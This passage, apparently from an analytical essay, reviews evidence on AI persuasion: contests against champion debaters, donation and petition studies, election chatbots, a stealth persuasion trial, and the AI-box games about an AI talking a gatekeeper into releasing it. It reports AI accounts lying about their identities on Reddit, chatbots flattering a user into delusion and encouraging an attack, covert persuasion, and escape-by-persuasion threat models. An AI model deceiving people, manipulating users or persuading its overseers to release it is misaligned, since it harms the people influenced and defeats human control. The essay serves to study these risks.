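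In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policy positions, such as returning the Parthenon Marbles or allowing more immigration. The text conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told the listeners whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI persuaders included several leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They were instructed to concentrate on information, the strategy that had worked best in the *Levers* experiments.

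To find strong human opponents, the researchers held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people had 9,475 persuasive conversations, and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to argue, and had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

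In each of these expert groups, the best persuader won £1,000 and the next three won smaller prizes. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
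| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about 8 more hours of preparation | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads are measured against the AI's average over all three experiments, and the last against the AI in the coached debaters' experiment. The uncoached debaters were 6 points behind when compared only with the AI they had competed against.

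No individual human did as well as the AI either. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, while the AI averaged 13.9 in the first two experiments. Persuaders in those experiments averaged only about 8 to 25 conversations each, depending on the group, so Hackenburg and colleagues moved each person's estimate towards their group's average to reduce the risk of mistaking luck for talent. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone could have produced about 16.

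The researchers estimated that human persuaders of the same kind typically differed by only about 0.7 points, so a far more gifted debater would have gained only a point or two more than an average one. World champions presumably differ by more than that in front of a live audience. A short typed chat with a stranger may give people little chance to use whatever made Bill Clinton exceptional. If so, the AI beat some very skilled people at a task that let them use little of their skill.

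The rules also put the humans at a disadvantage. They couldn't paste in prepared text, a restriction meant to stop them from using AI, and they couldn't type while waiting for the other person's reply. Canvassers had to write instead of speak. Until the coaching began, none of the human persuaders learned how much they had changed anyone's views, while the AI's instructions drew on earlier research into what persuades people. Even so, the AI's lead held on all ten issues, which makes it hard to dismiss. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review of two years of its research, cautiously concludes that AI can outperform human experts in short text conversations.

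### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment tested whether debaters could improve by studying the AI that beat them, as chess players have done with chess programs. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions and review their own earlier conversations, each marked with how much it had persuaded the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

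The debaters began writing messages that were 19 per cent longer and making 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. But their effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

The other half of the experiment handicapped the AI. In the first contest, the debaters had taken 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI had written 294 words in less than a second. The researchers now made the AI wait about 92 seconds before replying and told it to keep its messages as short as the debaters'.

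Language models are bad at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers reset the limit every day. If E is the length they wanted on average, M the average so far and p the share of the planned conversations already finished, the next target was

(E − p × M) / (1 − p).

For example, if the models had averaged 60 words over the first 40 per cent of conversations and the goal was 51, the new target would be (51 − 24) / 0.6, or 45 words. The final average was 55.

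With limits on both speed and length, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The limited AI was also 4.2 points less persuasive than the same models running normally. Because the computer randomly assigned each listener a version, the limits must have caused that difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the limits mattered mainly because they reduced the amount of information. The normal AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Listeners rated the slowed AI almost 12 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Their ratings for feeling understood and enjoyment fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Once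 the researchers allowed for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans.

This part of the case is weaker than the result about speed. The researchers assigned the limits at random, but they didn't separately assign the number of claims, and shorter, slower messages differ from long, fast ones in other ways. Even if making more claims does make a message more persuasive, the reason is unclear. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Listeners may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

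Another possibility is that long, instant replies leave people no time to think of objections. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner. If so, the AI's effects should have faded faster than the human persuaders', but a later survey found no sign that they did.

Accuracy seems to have made little difference. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a partner's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

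In the quiz experiment, by contrast, part of Claude's advantage seemed to come from words of strong conviction, such as "absolutely" or "completely". But in the policy conversations, the AI used fewer such words than the humans did. Perhaps people are swayed more by confidence when choosing between two answers to a factual question they can't check, and more by information when weighing up a policy.

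### Getting people to act

The fourth experiment gave each listener a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average than people in the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. The claim that AI raised more than three times as much is based on these figures (the June version of the paper said nearly three times). The ratio compares only the extra money given above the control group. If the control group had given 30p each, the totals would have been about 37p for the canvassers and 51p for the AI. The ratio is also imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect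 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p difference between AI and canvassers is estimated much more precisely, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p.

Most of the difference came from larger gifts. The average gift among donors was about 13p higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more. Participants made a real choice, but they were only deciding whether to give away part of a pound they had received a few minutes earlier.

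In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. AI models instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade first talked to them for about seven minutes. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive messages from the organisation. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

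These studies had no human persuaders, so they show that AI can get people to act but can't show that it does so better than humans. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared their results with earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassers, and found that the AI's effects were similar or larger. That comparison is loose because the earlier experiments used different petitions and different people.

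The petition results also complicate the explanation based on information. The second study tested eight strategies. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue changed attitudes most but increased signatures least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies added 23.7. Across the strategies, the effect on attitudes had no detectable correlation with the effect on signing, but a real correlation would have been easy to miss with only eight strategies that had fairly similar effects on signing.

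One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Someone who already agrees may need prompting more than another fact. This could strengthen or weaken the argument about dangerous AI. An AI that needs officers for a coup might do best to find discontented ones and get them to act, which takes less persuasive power than converting loyal ones. But the guard at the terminal has resolved to refuse, so he is more like the people who hadn't supported the petition.

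The donation contest did not include a slowed-down AI, so it does not show whether Claude beat the canvassers by giving more facts in the time available or by choosing better ones. Listeners rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven kinds of appeal the researchers asked about, including emotional ones, but people who feel convinced by someone may rate that person highly on everything.

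AISI has also tested people who had a reason to resist. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, an AISI researcher describes deceptive games with 16,000 people, who had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI, and calls AI systems superhuman at extracting secrets in these games. This is closer to the guard's situation than a chat about the monarchy is. But players who took the AI for a human had no reason to resist, and passing as human is a different skill from winning over someone who knows they are talking to an AI.

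### What was left after several months

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked the listeners from their contests to answer the same questions again. The policy conversations had taken place 5 to 10 months earlier. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

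People from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

A lead of 1.5 points most of a year after a single conversation would be useful to a campaign that could afford millions of conversations. A lead that lasts this long is also less likely to come from listeners telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But it is much weaker than the influence that gets a recruit to change his life for a cause. The researchers have not yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether each would fade like the first.

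### A gap in intelligence or in output

The slowed AI had the same knowledge and reasoning ability as the normal one, but limiting its speed and length eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. On the simplest reading, the contests measured a gap in how fast and how much each side could write. A debater who could type 300 good words in a second might have done as well as the normal AI.

No debater could do that, and slow typing is only part of the reason. Writing six or seven relevant claims in answer to whatever a stranger has just said also requires wide knowledge, quick recall and some judgement about what to include. So this result, like those of the *Levers* experiments, gives the transfer premise some support. The support is weaker than it looks, because inaccurate claims take less knowledge to produce and seemed to work about as well as accurate ones.

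Success with short messages depends more on choosing the right words, and the AI did only as well as coached champions with them. Matching the champions is impressive, since ordinary people had only about half their effect. But the influence gap is the AI's lead over the best human persuaders, and the experiment found no such lead when speed and length were equal.

The distinction hardly matters for the moderate version of the argument, because a voter whom an AI persuades with 37 claims casts the same vote as one it persuades with a single brilliant remark. The AI's speed is also a permanent advantage, though rival campaigners could reduce it by giving their canvassers prepared paragraphs to paste or an AI to write for them. The contest would then be between people with different tools, much as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

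The distinction matters more when someone extrapolates to a much more intelligent machine, because the listener's reading speed limits how much more output can help. Six messages of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs more than seven minutes for that, about half of a 14-minute conversation. So even a listener who did nothing but read could take in only about twice as much. The drop from 37 claims to 12 cost the AI 4.2 points. If claims were responsible for all of that, and the logarithmic pattern continued, doubling them would add

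4.2 × ln 2 / ln(37/12) ≈ 2.6 points.

That would bring the AI's effect to between 16 and 17 points. An AI that relied on saying more would gain little beyond that in a conversation of this length, however intelligent it was. To have a much larger effect, it would have to choose its words better than the champions do. The models of early 2026 had not shown that they could do this, though later models might. Repeating the slowed-down contest with each new generation would show whether AI is starting to surpass the champions in skill as well as speed.

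## Whether people would listen outside the laboratory

In the contests of 2026, researchers paid people to read and reply to whatever the AI or the debater wrote, so the contests can't test the access premise. Outside the laboratory, a voter who gets an unexpected text from a campaign can delete it unread.

### Looking for the effect in elections and sales

Tadepalli argued in November 2026 that AI systems' persuasiveness in the laboratory does not carry over to the outside world. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the systems that beat champion debaters. He reasoned that if those systems were as persuasive outside the laboratory, their effects should be visible in elections and online propaganda, but he found no sign of them.

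Tadepalli's main example is the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. The same figure appears in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Tadepalli writes that Republicans did about 90 per cent of this spending and lost badly. Deck attributes 90 per cent of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups, which may not be the same as 90 per cent of the money. A bigger problem is that these ads are only videos made with AI tools. They can't answer objections, which AI did so well against the debaters, so their failure is weak evidence about AI in conversation.

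Tadepalli also points out that polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas effective AI messaging should have helped Republicans beat their polls. But polls are wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. If the ads gained them one point and something else lost them five, the result would be the same.

The chatbots that some campaigns used to text voters are closer to what the trials tested. Some of these chatbots try to change voters' minds, while others mostly record what voters care about. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who used chatbots although he is "personally pretty against AI".

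Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If such a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1,700 reply and between 170 and 340 have a long conversation. A chatbot that won over all of them would gain at most 340 votes, about a third of 1 per cent of the people it texted. Firms that sell the chatbots report more engagement in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), where they say that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply and 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. Even then, a perfect persuader could win over no more than 2 per cent of the people texted through long exchanges. More skill at arguing would therefore gain very little, though a cleverer first message might get more replies.

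Foreign propaganda is another of his examples. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported on influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations in its first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads. Many operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Fluent writing evidently doesn't bring an audience. But the first report covers models from early 2024 and only the operations that OpenAI caught.

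Tadepalli's last piece of evidence is his own experience of social media, where he sees many automated accounts and no sign that they persuade anyone. This is the weakest part of his case, because people notice the accounts that fail to pass as human but may not recognize the ones that succeed.

Sales teams and political consultants have a strong incentive to adopt a tool that persuades better than they do. Linch observes that software engineers took up AI very quickly, while uptake in persuasion-heavy industries looks about normal for office work. The limited data on particular trades are consistent with this. In AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026), 38 per cent of American political consultants named drafting proposals and internal documents among the most valuable uses of AI, and only 16 per cent named creative content such as videos and ad copy. In a survey reported in Dynamic Business'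 *Turns out the scariest sales tactic is also the most effective one* (2026), 153 sales managers and representatives rated every human-led tactic above every automated one. A sales-training company helped run the survey, and salespeople may be biased about whether a machine could replace them.

Linch's October rating put AI below the median professional because of this mismatch, as Linch gives more weight to an overall impression of real-world effects than to laboratory experiments. But such a rating combines how persuasive AI is with whether people listen to it. A skilled saleswoman sells nothing if nobody lets her in, so her sales record wouldn't show how good she is.

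The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, against $100 for traditional campaigning, when the cost of reaching people is included. An AI conversation costs very little, so most of that money presumably goes on reaching people. The estimate also relies on survey experiments for the share of listeners who change their minds. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, the same research found that traditional methods still scale better.

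### How little human campaigns change votes

Tadepalli assumes that a much better persuader would visibly affect an election, which human persuaders seldom do. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 49 field experiments. In a typical one, a campaign contacts randomly chosen voters by post, by phone or at the door, and researchers later compare their choices with those of voters the campaign left alone. The paper's best estimate of the average effect on voters' choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

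They found two exceptions. Campaigns changed votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Contact long before election day also had an immediate effect, but it faded.

Inattention can't be the whole reason campaign ads have small effects. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published 59 experiments in which they showed 34,000 people ads from the 2016 presidential campaign. These people had agreed to watch, but the effects were still small, regardless of who made the ad or who watched it. By the time of a general election, most voters know which party they prefer, and they also hear the other side's answer to anything a campaign tells them.

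If skilled canvassers change almost no votes, an AI three times as good might also change almost none, and its greater skill wouldn't show in the results. The difficulty of changing votes weakens Tadepalli's inference that AI lacks skill in the field. It also makes AI less of a threat to elections, at least through persuading voters.

Researchers had AI systems talk to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and the effects were several times larger than those of typical political ads. But the researchers had arranged the conversations, and no rival AI spoke to the same voters afterward. If two parties had equally good chatbots and equal access to voters, much of the chatbots' influence might cancel out.

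### A chatbot that waited for an opening

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report the best test of the access premise so far in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving participants four weeks to get used to the service, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

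For eight weeks, the chatbot in the stealth group argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject came up naturally, for instance in a conversation about jobs. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in the laboratory trials.

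The eight-week stealth campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The stealth campaign would have shifted it by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

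One reason was that the chatbot seldom had an opening to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had heard anything about it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it.

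Rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the stealth group raised a person's chance of hearing at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from the people who heard one because of this, the average effect on them was about

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The stealth arguments were also short. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open chat. And the researchers measured the effect of the open chat immediately, while a stealth user might have read the argument weeks before. Among people who had an opening in the last day before the final survey, the corresponding estimate was 0.14, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

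The chatbot could have pushed harder, but users still noticed a difference. They rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the ordinary chatbot, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although their use had not yet fallen. Cruder attempts are easier to spot. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments, and newspapers soon reported it.

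Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected views on it to be easy to change and chances to bring it up to be common. They also paid participants to have ten conversations a week, so ordinary use would probably offer fewer chances to persuade. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. On the other hand, a determined company could go beyond changing a chatbot's instructions and train the model to persuade, or have it draw on biased sources. The participants also knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material.

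People's trust in AI seems to depend on the setting. In a study described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, researchers added AI disclaimers to a mixture of real and fake videos, and voters distrusted the labeled videos more. Conversation may be different. In experiments described in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026), everyone argued with a language model, but some people believed it was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. The experiments used topics such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may defend their political views harder.

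### People who were already listening

An AI can reach people without interrupting them by finding those who have asked for an argument. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a "delta" to any comment that does. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there that posted more than 1,700 comments. For some comments, a second model first guessed the original poster's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

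The researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. Linch puts the AI at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In an earlier test by OpenAI, paid raters placed similar arguments by GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the difference as a sign that laboratory tests can understate what AI can do.

The accounts also lied, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. When the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, users were furious, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish. Linch thinks the deceit makes the experiment more realistic, because an AI trying to seize power would lie too.

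The success rate calls for considerable caution. The human comments included hasty ones from people who had no particular wish to win and no prize for doing so. An invented personal history may have earned deltas that the same argument would not have earned without it. A delta records a public concession, and no follow-up showed whether the new opinion lasted. Without a published paper, other researchers can't check the data. Most importantly, the posters had come to the forum to hear the other side. The experiment shows that AI can be very persuasive with people who are already listening and can go undetected among them for months.

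Some people give chatbots far more attention than any forum user does. In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the *New York Times* described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks. The chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the codes protecting the internet, and he wrote to the authorities to warn them. He had repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, and it had assured him that it was. He began to recover after he described the idea to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

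Attachment can also lead people to act. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, meaning to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend, and it had encouraged him when he told it about his plan. In a much milder case, users who had grown fond of GPT-4o protested when OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, and the company restored it for paying customers.

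Nobody knows how often chatbots cause delusions. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and about 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT has several hundred million weekly users, so 0.07 per cent is hundreds of thousands of people. But these figures are based on signs in conversations, and many of the people would have been ill without a chatbot.

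These systems were not more intelligent than their users in any general sense. Brooks's chatbot mostly agreed with him, praised him and never got tired, and attacking the Queen was Chail's own idea. The cases show that many hours of contact can give an unremarkable machine great influence over a few people. They don't show that the machine could choose what those people believed, and they give no reason to think that the same contact would influence most others.

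### Why the effect is missing

Slow adoption could explain the missing effect. AI may persuade well in the world, but few people have used it properly yet. If so, campaigns that hold AI conversations should already do better than similar campaigns that don't, and the difference should grow as others copy them. Campaigns have adopted AI ads quickly, spending more than 3,000 times as much on them in 2026 as in 2024. Persuasive conversations seem less widespread, since one of the firms in NPR's report had worked with only about 50 campaigns. But wider adoption wouldn't raise the low reply rates, and might lower them further as more chatbots text the same voters.

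Another possibility is that AI is already changing minds and nobody has noticed. If so, randomised experiments should find clear effects where election results and searches for fake accounts find none. AI persuasion can escape notice, as it did in Zurich's experiment, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. However, Velez and colleagues had a control group and a record of every conversation, and they still found very little effect. An effect of a point or so could easily go unnoticed in an election result, but their experiment would be much less likely to miss a large effect from a chatbot's hidden instructions.

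If laboratory skill doesn't carry over, effects should stay small even with wide AI use and good measurement. The eight-week experiment fits this prediction best, but it also shows that the chatbots could still persuade people. Users of the same service changed their views a lot once they had a full conversation about basic income. The main thing the stealth chatbot lacked was such a conversation. Contested elections add another obstacle, because voters who do listen have usually made up their minds.

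For political persuasion, then, lack of access is most likely the main cause, and slow adoption probably adds to it. Greater intelligence would help only to the extent that it helped an AI get attention, perhaps by writing a better first message or by being so useful that people came to it. All the discouraging evidence concerns persuaders that have to interrupt people or wait for an opening. The guard at the terminal talks to the AI because that is his job, and people who treat an AI as a companion or trusted adviser start the conversation themselves. The failure of campaign texts gives hardly any reason to doubt that an AI would have access to people like these.

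## The AI-box games and the charge of unmeasured intuition

Since 2002, people have acted out the scene with the guard at the terminal as a game devised by Yudkowsky. One player takes the part of the AI and tries to persuade the other, the gatekeeper, to let it out. The gatekeeper has decided beforehand to keep it in. Yudkowsky's wins as the AI are the best-known evidence for the strong version of the argument.

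### The games and their results

People who wanted to keep an AI sealed up told Yudkowsky that they could always refuse if it tried to manipulate them. On 7 July 2002, a subscriber to the mailing list called the game ridiculous and asked what it would prove. Yudkowsky replied that people kept telling him they couldn't imagine anything that would convince them against their will, even coming from an AI beyond human ability. He meant the game to show that they were wrong.

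The players type to each other for at least two hours. The AI player may lie, but can't offer real bribes or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may resist by any means, including being unreasonable or dropping out of character. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets it out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release it doesn't count. The players may reveal only the result unless both agree to share more. Yudkowsky kept his own conversations secret because he didn't want people to read them and say, "Oh, well, I wouldn't have been convinced by that."

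Yudkowsky won both of his 2002 games, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, with $10 at stake in one and $20 in the other. He wrote his suggested rules only after those games. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), he reports three more, against people who had offered him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

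Other people then tried, including a LessWrong user called Tuxedage, who lost his first game as the AI in January 2013 after five hours and about 14,000 words. He reported one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. He next lost two games as the AI to people who had each paid $300 to play, and later won another. He put his record at three wins and three losses, which seems to include his win as gatekeeper.

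In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015), pinkgothic describes playing the AI and beating a gatekeeper who had put the AI's chances at zero. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, from about 2024, a software engineer known as datawitch describes expecting that it would be impossible to lose, then letting out the AI, played by a housemate named Ra, after about four hours.

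| AI player | Games as the AI | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, for $10 and $20 | 2 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky, for thousands of dollars | 3 | 1 |
| Tuxedage | 5 | 2 |
| pinkgothic | 1 | 1 |
| Ra | 1 | 1 |

At least three other people have played the AI and lost, including one in the 2020s who gave up before time ran out. Counting these games, the AI has escaped in seven of 15.

### What a win is worth

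Yudkowsky calls the games "strictly anecdotal evidence". He played only five and escaped in three. Even if he had chosen his gatekeepers at random, a 95 per cent confidence interval for his true success rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. But they were volunteers from a small circle of people interested in AI, and some of them paid to play.

Yudkowsky won both low-stakes AI-box games, but only one of the three in which letting him out cost the gatekeeper thousands of dollars. People could resist harder when more is at stake, but the difference could also be chance: if three wins fell at random among five games, both low-stakes games would be wins 30% of the time. He also thought the later gatekeepers were merely curious, not sincerely convinced that even a superhuman AI would fail to persuade them.

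Nobody knows how many games people have played without reporting them. Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that, as far as he knew, only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI, out of a great many attempts. In a comment on datawitch's account, a reader who had won as gatekeeper wondered whether people don't bother to report gatekeeper wins because they are so predictable. Suppose the AI escapes in 10 games out of 100. If every escape leads to a post but only one failure in nine does, readers will find ten escapes and ten failures, and conclude that the AI wins half the time.

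The secrecy also means that when a gatekeeper announces that he let the AI out, outsiders can't tell whether the AI player talked him into it or only into saying so, perhaps because a surprising result would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. For some of Tuxedage's games, a third person read the conversation and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. That makes crude cheating less likely, but a gatekeeper might still half want to lose. Several gatekeepers agreed with Yudkowsky from the start. Alexei, one of Tuxedage's opponents, gave him a 2 per cent chance of winning but thought a real AI would have a 99 per cent chance.

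Pinkgothic published most of the conversation with his gatekeeper, who consented. One reader wrote, much as Yudkowsky had predicted, that he would never do what this gatekeeper did if he were worried that the AI was unfriendly. But he also thought the conversation showed very convincingly that somebody would let a real AI out. Another reader accepted that the game had taken place but still didn't believe the result.

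The gatekeeper also knows that nothing terrible will happen if he gives in, so giving in during a game doesn't show that he would release a real AI. Before the game, pinkgothic expected to lose and did not claim to be a persuasive arguer. Pinkgothic thought the gatekeeper's immersion in his role in that game made it harder for him to step outside the story. If such immersion decides games, they measure how absorbed the gatekeeper is at least as much as how persuasive the AI player is.

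One of datawitch's readers suggested looking at prisons instead. Prisoners talk to staff every day and have every reason to want to get out, but they almost never talk anyone into helping them escape. In 2015, however, Joyce Mitchell, who worked in the tailor shop of a New York prison, smuggled tools to two murderers who had won her over. They escaped, and she went to prison herself. Her case is better evidence than any of the games that one person can talk another into a ruinous act, but the persuasion took months of daily contact, and the case made headlines because it was unusual.

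Defenders of the games reply that a human's success sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. Datawitch points out that the person playing the AI isn't superintelligent, has only a couple of hours, and can escape only if the gatekeeper agrees, so these players' wins are at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could escape too. Tuxedage adds that a real AI might have months or years, and a staff of gatekeepers to choose from.

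A machine that could type anything a human could, and choose what to type at least as well, would do at least as well as a human in the same game. But this lower bound applies only to the game. Someone guarding a real AI would have far more to lose than Ra's housemate did, and could call a colleague or walk away. The AI, though, might have something real to offer, such as a cure for the guard's sick daughter. The bound would hold in real life only if the machine's advantages made up for the guard's stronger reasons to refuse, and no game has tested that.

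The games also involve no gap in intelligence, because both players are human. A win by Ra is some evidence of how persuadable people are, but it doesn't show how much a thousandfold increase in ability would add.

The games do support the narrower point that Yudkowsky set out to make in 2002. When people can't think of an argument that would convince them, he writes, it only means that they have searched for one and not yet found it. Three of Tuxedage's gatekeepers put his chances at 3 per cent or less, and all three gatekeepers won. Pinkgothic's gatekeeper and datawitch were at least as confident, and both lost. If each of the five had a 1 per cent chance of losing, two or more of them would lose only about once in a thousand such sets of games. Surprising losses were more likely to be written up, so that figure overstates the evidence that gatekeepers were overconfident. Still, people's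 certainty that they would refuse seems to be poor evidence that they would.

### Four unmeasured quantities

Even if every game had been a fraud, the strong version could be true, and even if every game was honest, it would lack most of the evidence it needs. The general criticism is that it depends on four quantities that nobody has measured:

1. how far persuasive skill can rise above the human range;
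2. how fast influence grows with capability at that height;
3. how much of the influence remains when the act would cost the person something serious;
4. how people adapt once they have experience of such persuaders.

Researchers have measured persuasive skill only up to about the level of champion debaters. AI beat the debaters in text conversations, but not when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. So even in the best trials, researchers have not observed a persuader that chooses its words much better than the best humans do.

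The growth of influence is even harder to predict, because very different curves can fit the same results. Suppose three generations of AI move opinion by 5, 8 and 10 points. The gains are 3 points and then 2, so each gain may be two thirds of the one before. If so, no later generation will pass 14 points. But with the same three results, the sixth generation could move opinion by 60 points because it is the first to understand its listeners well enough to plan a whole conversation.

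Participants in the trials have had little at stake, such as part of a £1 bonus or a signature on a petition. The studies therefore don't show how quickly an AI's influence shrinks as the stakes rise. It might fall steadily, halving each time the stakes grow tenfold, or it might collapse as soon as someone's job is at risk.

People might become warier, as quiz takers seemed to do when Liu and colleagues had Claude mislead them repeatedly. They might also come to trust an AI more if it is usually right. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or ask them to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. That was sensible for comparing persuaders, but the trials can't show how people would behave after a year of knowing that their partner was probably an AI trained to persuade them.

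A little arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much depends on these guesses. In one petition experiment, a chat with an AI raised the share of people who signed by about 20 percentage points. A pessimist might guess that a superintelligence would be three times as effective, that half of the effect would survive if the act put the person's job at risk, and that four fifths of the remainder would survive people's growing wariness:

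20 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24 guards in 100.

An optimist might guess that superintelligence would add only a fifth to the effect, that a thousandth would survive the cost and that three tenths would survive the wariness:

20 × 1.2 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0072 guards in 100, or about 7 in 100,000.

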